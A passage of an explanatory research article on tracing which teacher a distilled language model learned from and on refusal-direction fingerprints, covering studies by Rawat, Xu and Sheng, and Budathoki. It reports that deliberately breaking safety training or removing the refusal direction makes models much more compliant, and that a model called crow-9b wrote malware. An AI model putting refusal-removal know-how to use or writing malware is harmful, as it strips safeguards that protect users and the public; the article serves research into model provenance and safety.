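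The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates, including three Claude models, as the teacher of all six R1-Distill models and of s1.1-32B, another model trained on R1's reasoning. But when Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they couldn't identify the teacher of any of the seven. This seriously limits the method's use on Claude, because outsiders don't normally see Claude's full reasoning. Anthropic has that reasoning and could run a stronger test on any suspected student with public weights, if a suitable reference model exists.

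Choosing the likeliest teacher is also easier than deciding whether there was one. The method always ranks some candidate first, so Rawat and colleagues added a threshold for how far that candidate must lead the runner-up. The threshold worked well for new students of teachers already used to set it, but accuracy fell from 83% to 61% when the teacher was new. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases.

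Rawat and colleagues then tried the method on models whose teachers are unknown. Alibaba's QwQ-32B matched R1 best. It was also the closest available Qwen baseline for R1's political refusals, but if Alibaba trained it on R1's text, its few political refusals could have come from R1.

For R1, the top candidates included OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model. R1 also handled unusual characters in a way that fits training on o1's text. One of Rawat's co-authors works at OpenAI, which has its own complaints about distillation, but the paper treats these results as preliminary. The finding doesn't rule out Claude as another source. The only candidate Claude model older than R1 is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It supplied only final answers, and the method had failed when R1 supplied only final answers.

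Even a correct match wouldn't show where a student learned to refuse. The tests used mostly maths and reasoning prompts, so they could detect that a student had trained on Claude's worked solutions even if its refusals came entirely from its own developer. The method could also miss a developer that used Claude only as a grader. Rawat and colleagues leave open the case where one model writes the training text and another rewrites it, which could easily happen when developers clean their data.

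### Refusal directions as a fingerprint

A separate method identifies the starting model instead of the teacher. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the refusal direction for this. At each layer $\ell$ they compute

$$r_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}}{\left\|\mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}\right\|}$$

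where $\mu_\ell$ is the average activation at the last token of the prompt. They average these directions over the middle layers to get a fingerprint, then compare fingerprints by cosine similarity.

The fingerprint survives many common changes. The table gives the range across seven starting models for the first four kinds of change, and approximate values for the rest.

| Change to the starting model | Similarity to its original fingerprint |
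|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Training small added weights | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Deliberately breaking its safety training | about 0.5 |
| No relation between the models | near 0 |

Xu and Sheng correctly matched all 76 modified models in their main test to one of six original families. Their method requires access to activations, so outsiders can use it on open-weight Qwen or Kimi models but not on Claude.

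The fingerprint also couldn't reveal Claude as a teacher. Models that different companies pretrain from scratch arrange their activations differently, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine similarity close to zero. Two unrelated models could therefore refuse exactly the same requests and still have unrelated fingerprints. Training a Qwen model on Claude's text changes Qwen's activations without giving them Claude's arrangement.

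A closer comparison included one distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had a similarity of 0.57 to a compressed copy of Meta's safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B. Xu and Sheng attribute the weaker match to distillation, which they say passes on knowledge without preserving the original weights. That explanation doesn't fit this model, because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning an existing Llama.

DeepSeek trained R1's student from the pretrained version of Llama, before Meta's safety training. The student and the safety-trained Llama therefore share pretraining but not Meta's refusal training. Their similarity suggests that part of the fingerprint reflects how pretrained Llama represents harmful and harmless subjects, rather than how Meta taught it to refuse. Measuring the pretrained model the same way would show how large that part is.

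It is therefore risky to treat a surviving fingerprint as evidence that the refusal policy survived. About half of the similarity remained in the models whose safety training had been deliberately broken. The mismatch was even clearer in the Llama student from Budathoki and colleagues that became much more compliant though its direction hardly changed. A model can apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in much the same way but be less likely to act on the difference.

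Part of the original refusal mechanism can remain after distillation, since removing the refusal direction made Budathoki and colleagues' distilled Gemma and Qwen students much more compliant. But each student learned from a teacher in its own family, and nobody seems to have published the same test on a model trained on Claude's outputs.

Crow-9b would be a good candidate for testing whether a model keeps its starting model's refusal mechanism after training on Claude's outputs. A fingerprint match with Qwen3.5-9B would confirm its starting model but not explain why it wrote the malware. Researchers could then add Qwen's refusal direction to crow-9b's activations and repeat the malware requests. If crow-9b began refusing them but still answered harmless requests, training on Claude's outputs probably weakened its use of the refusal mechanism it inherited from Qwen without removing it.
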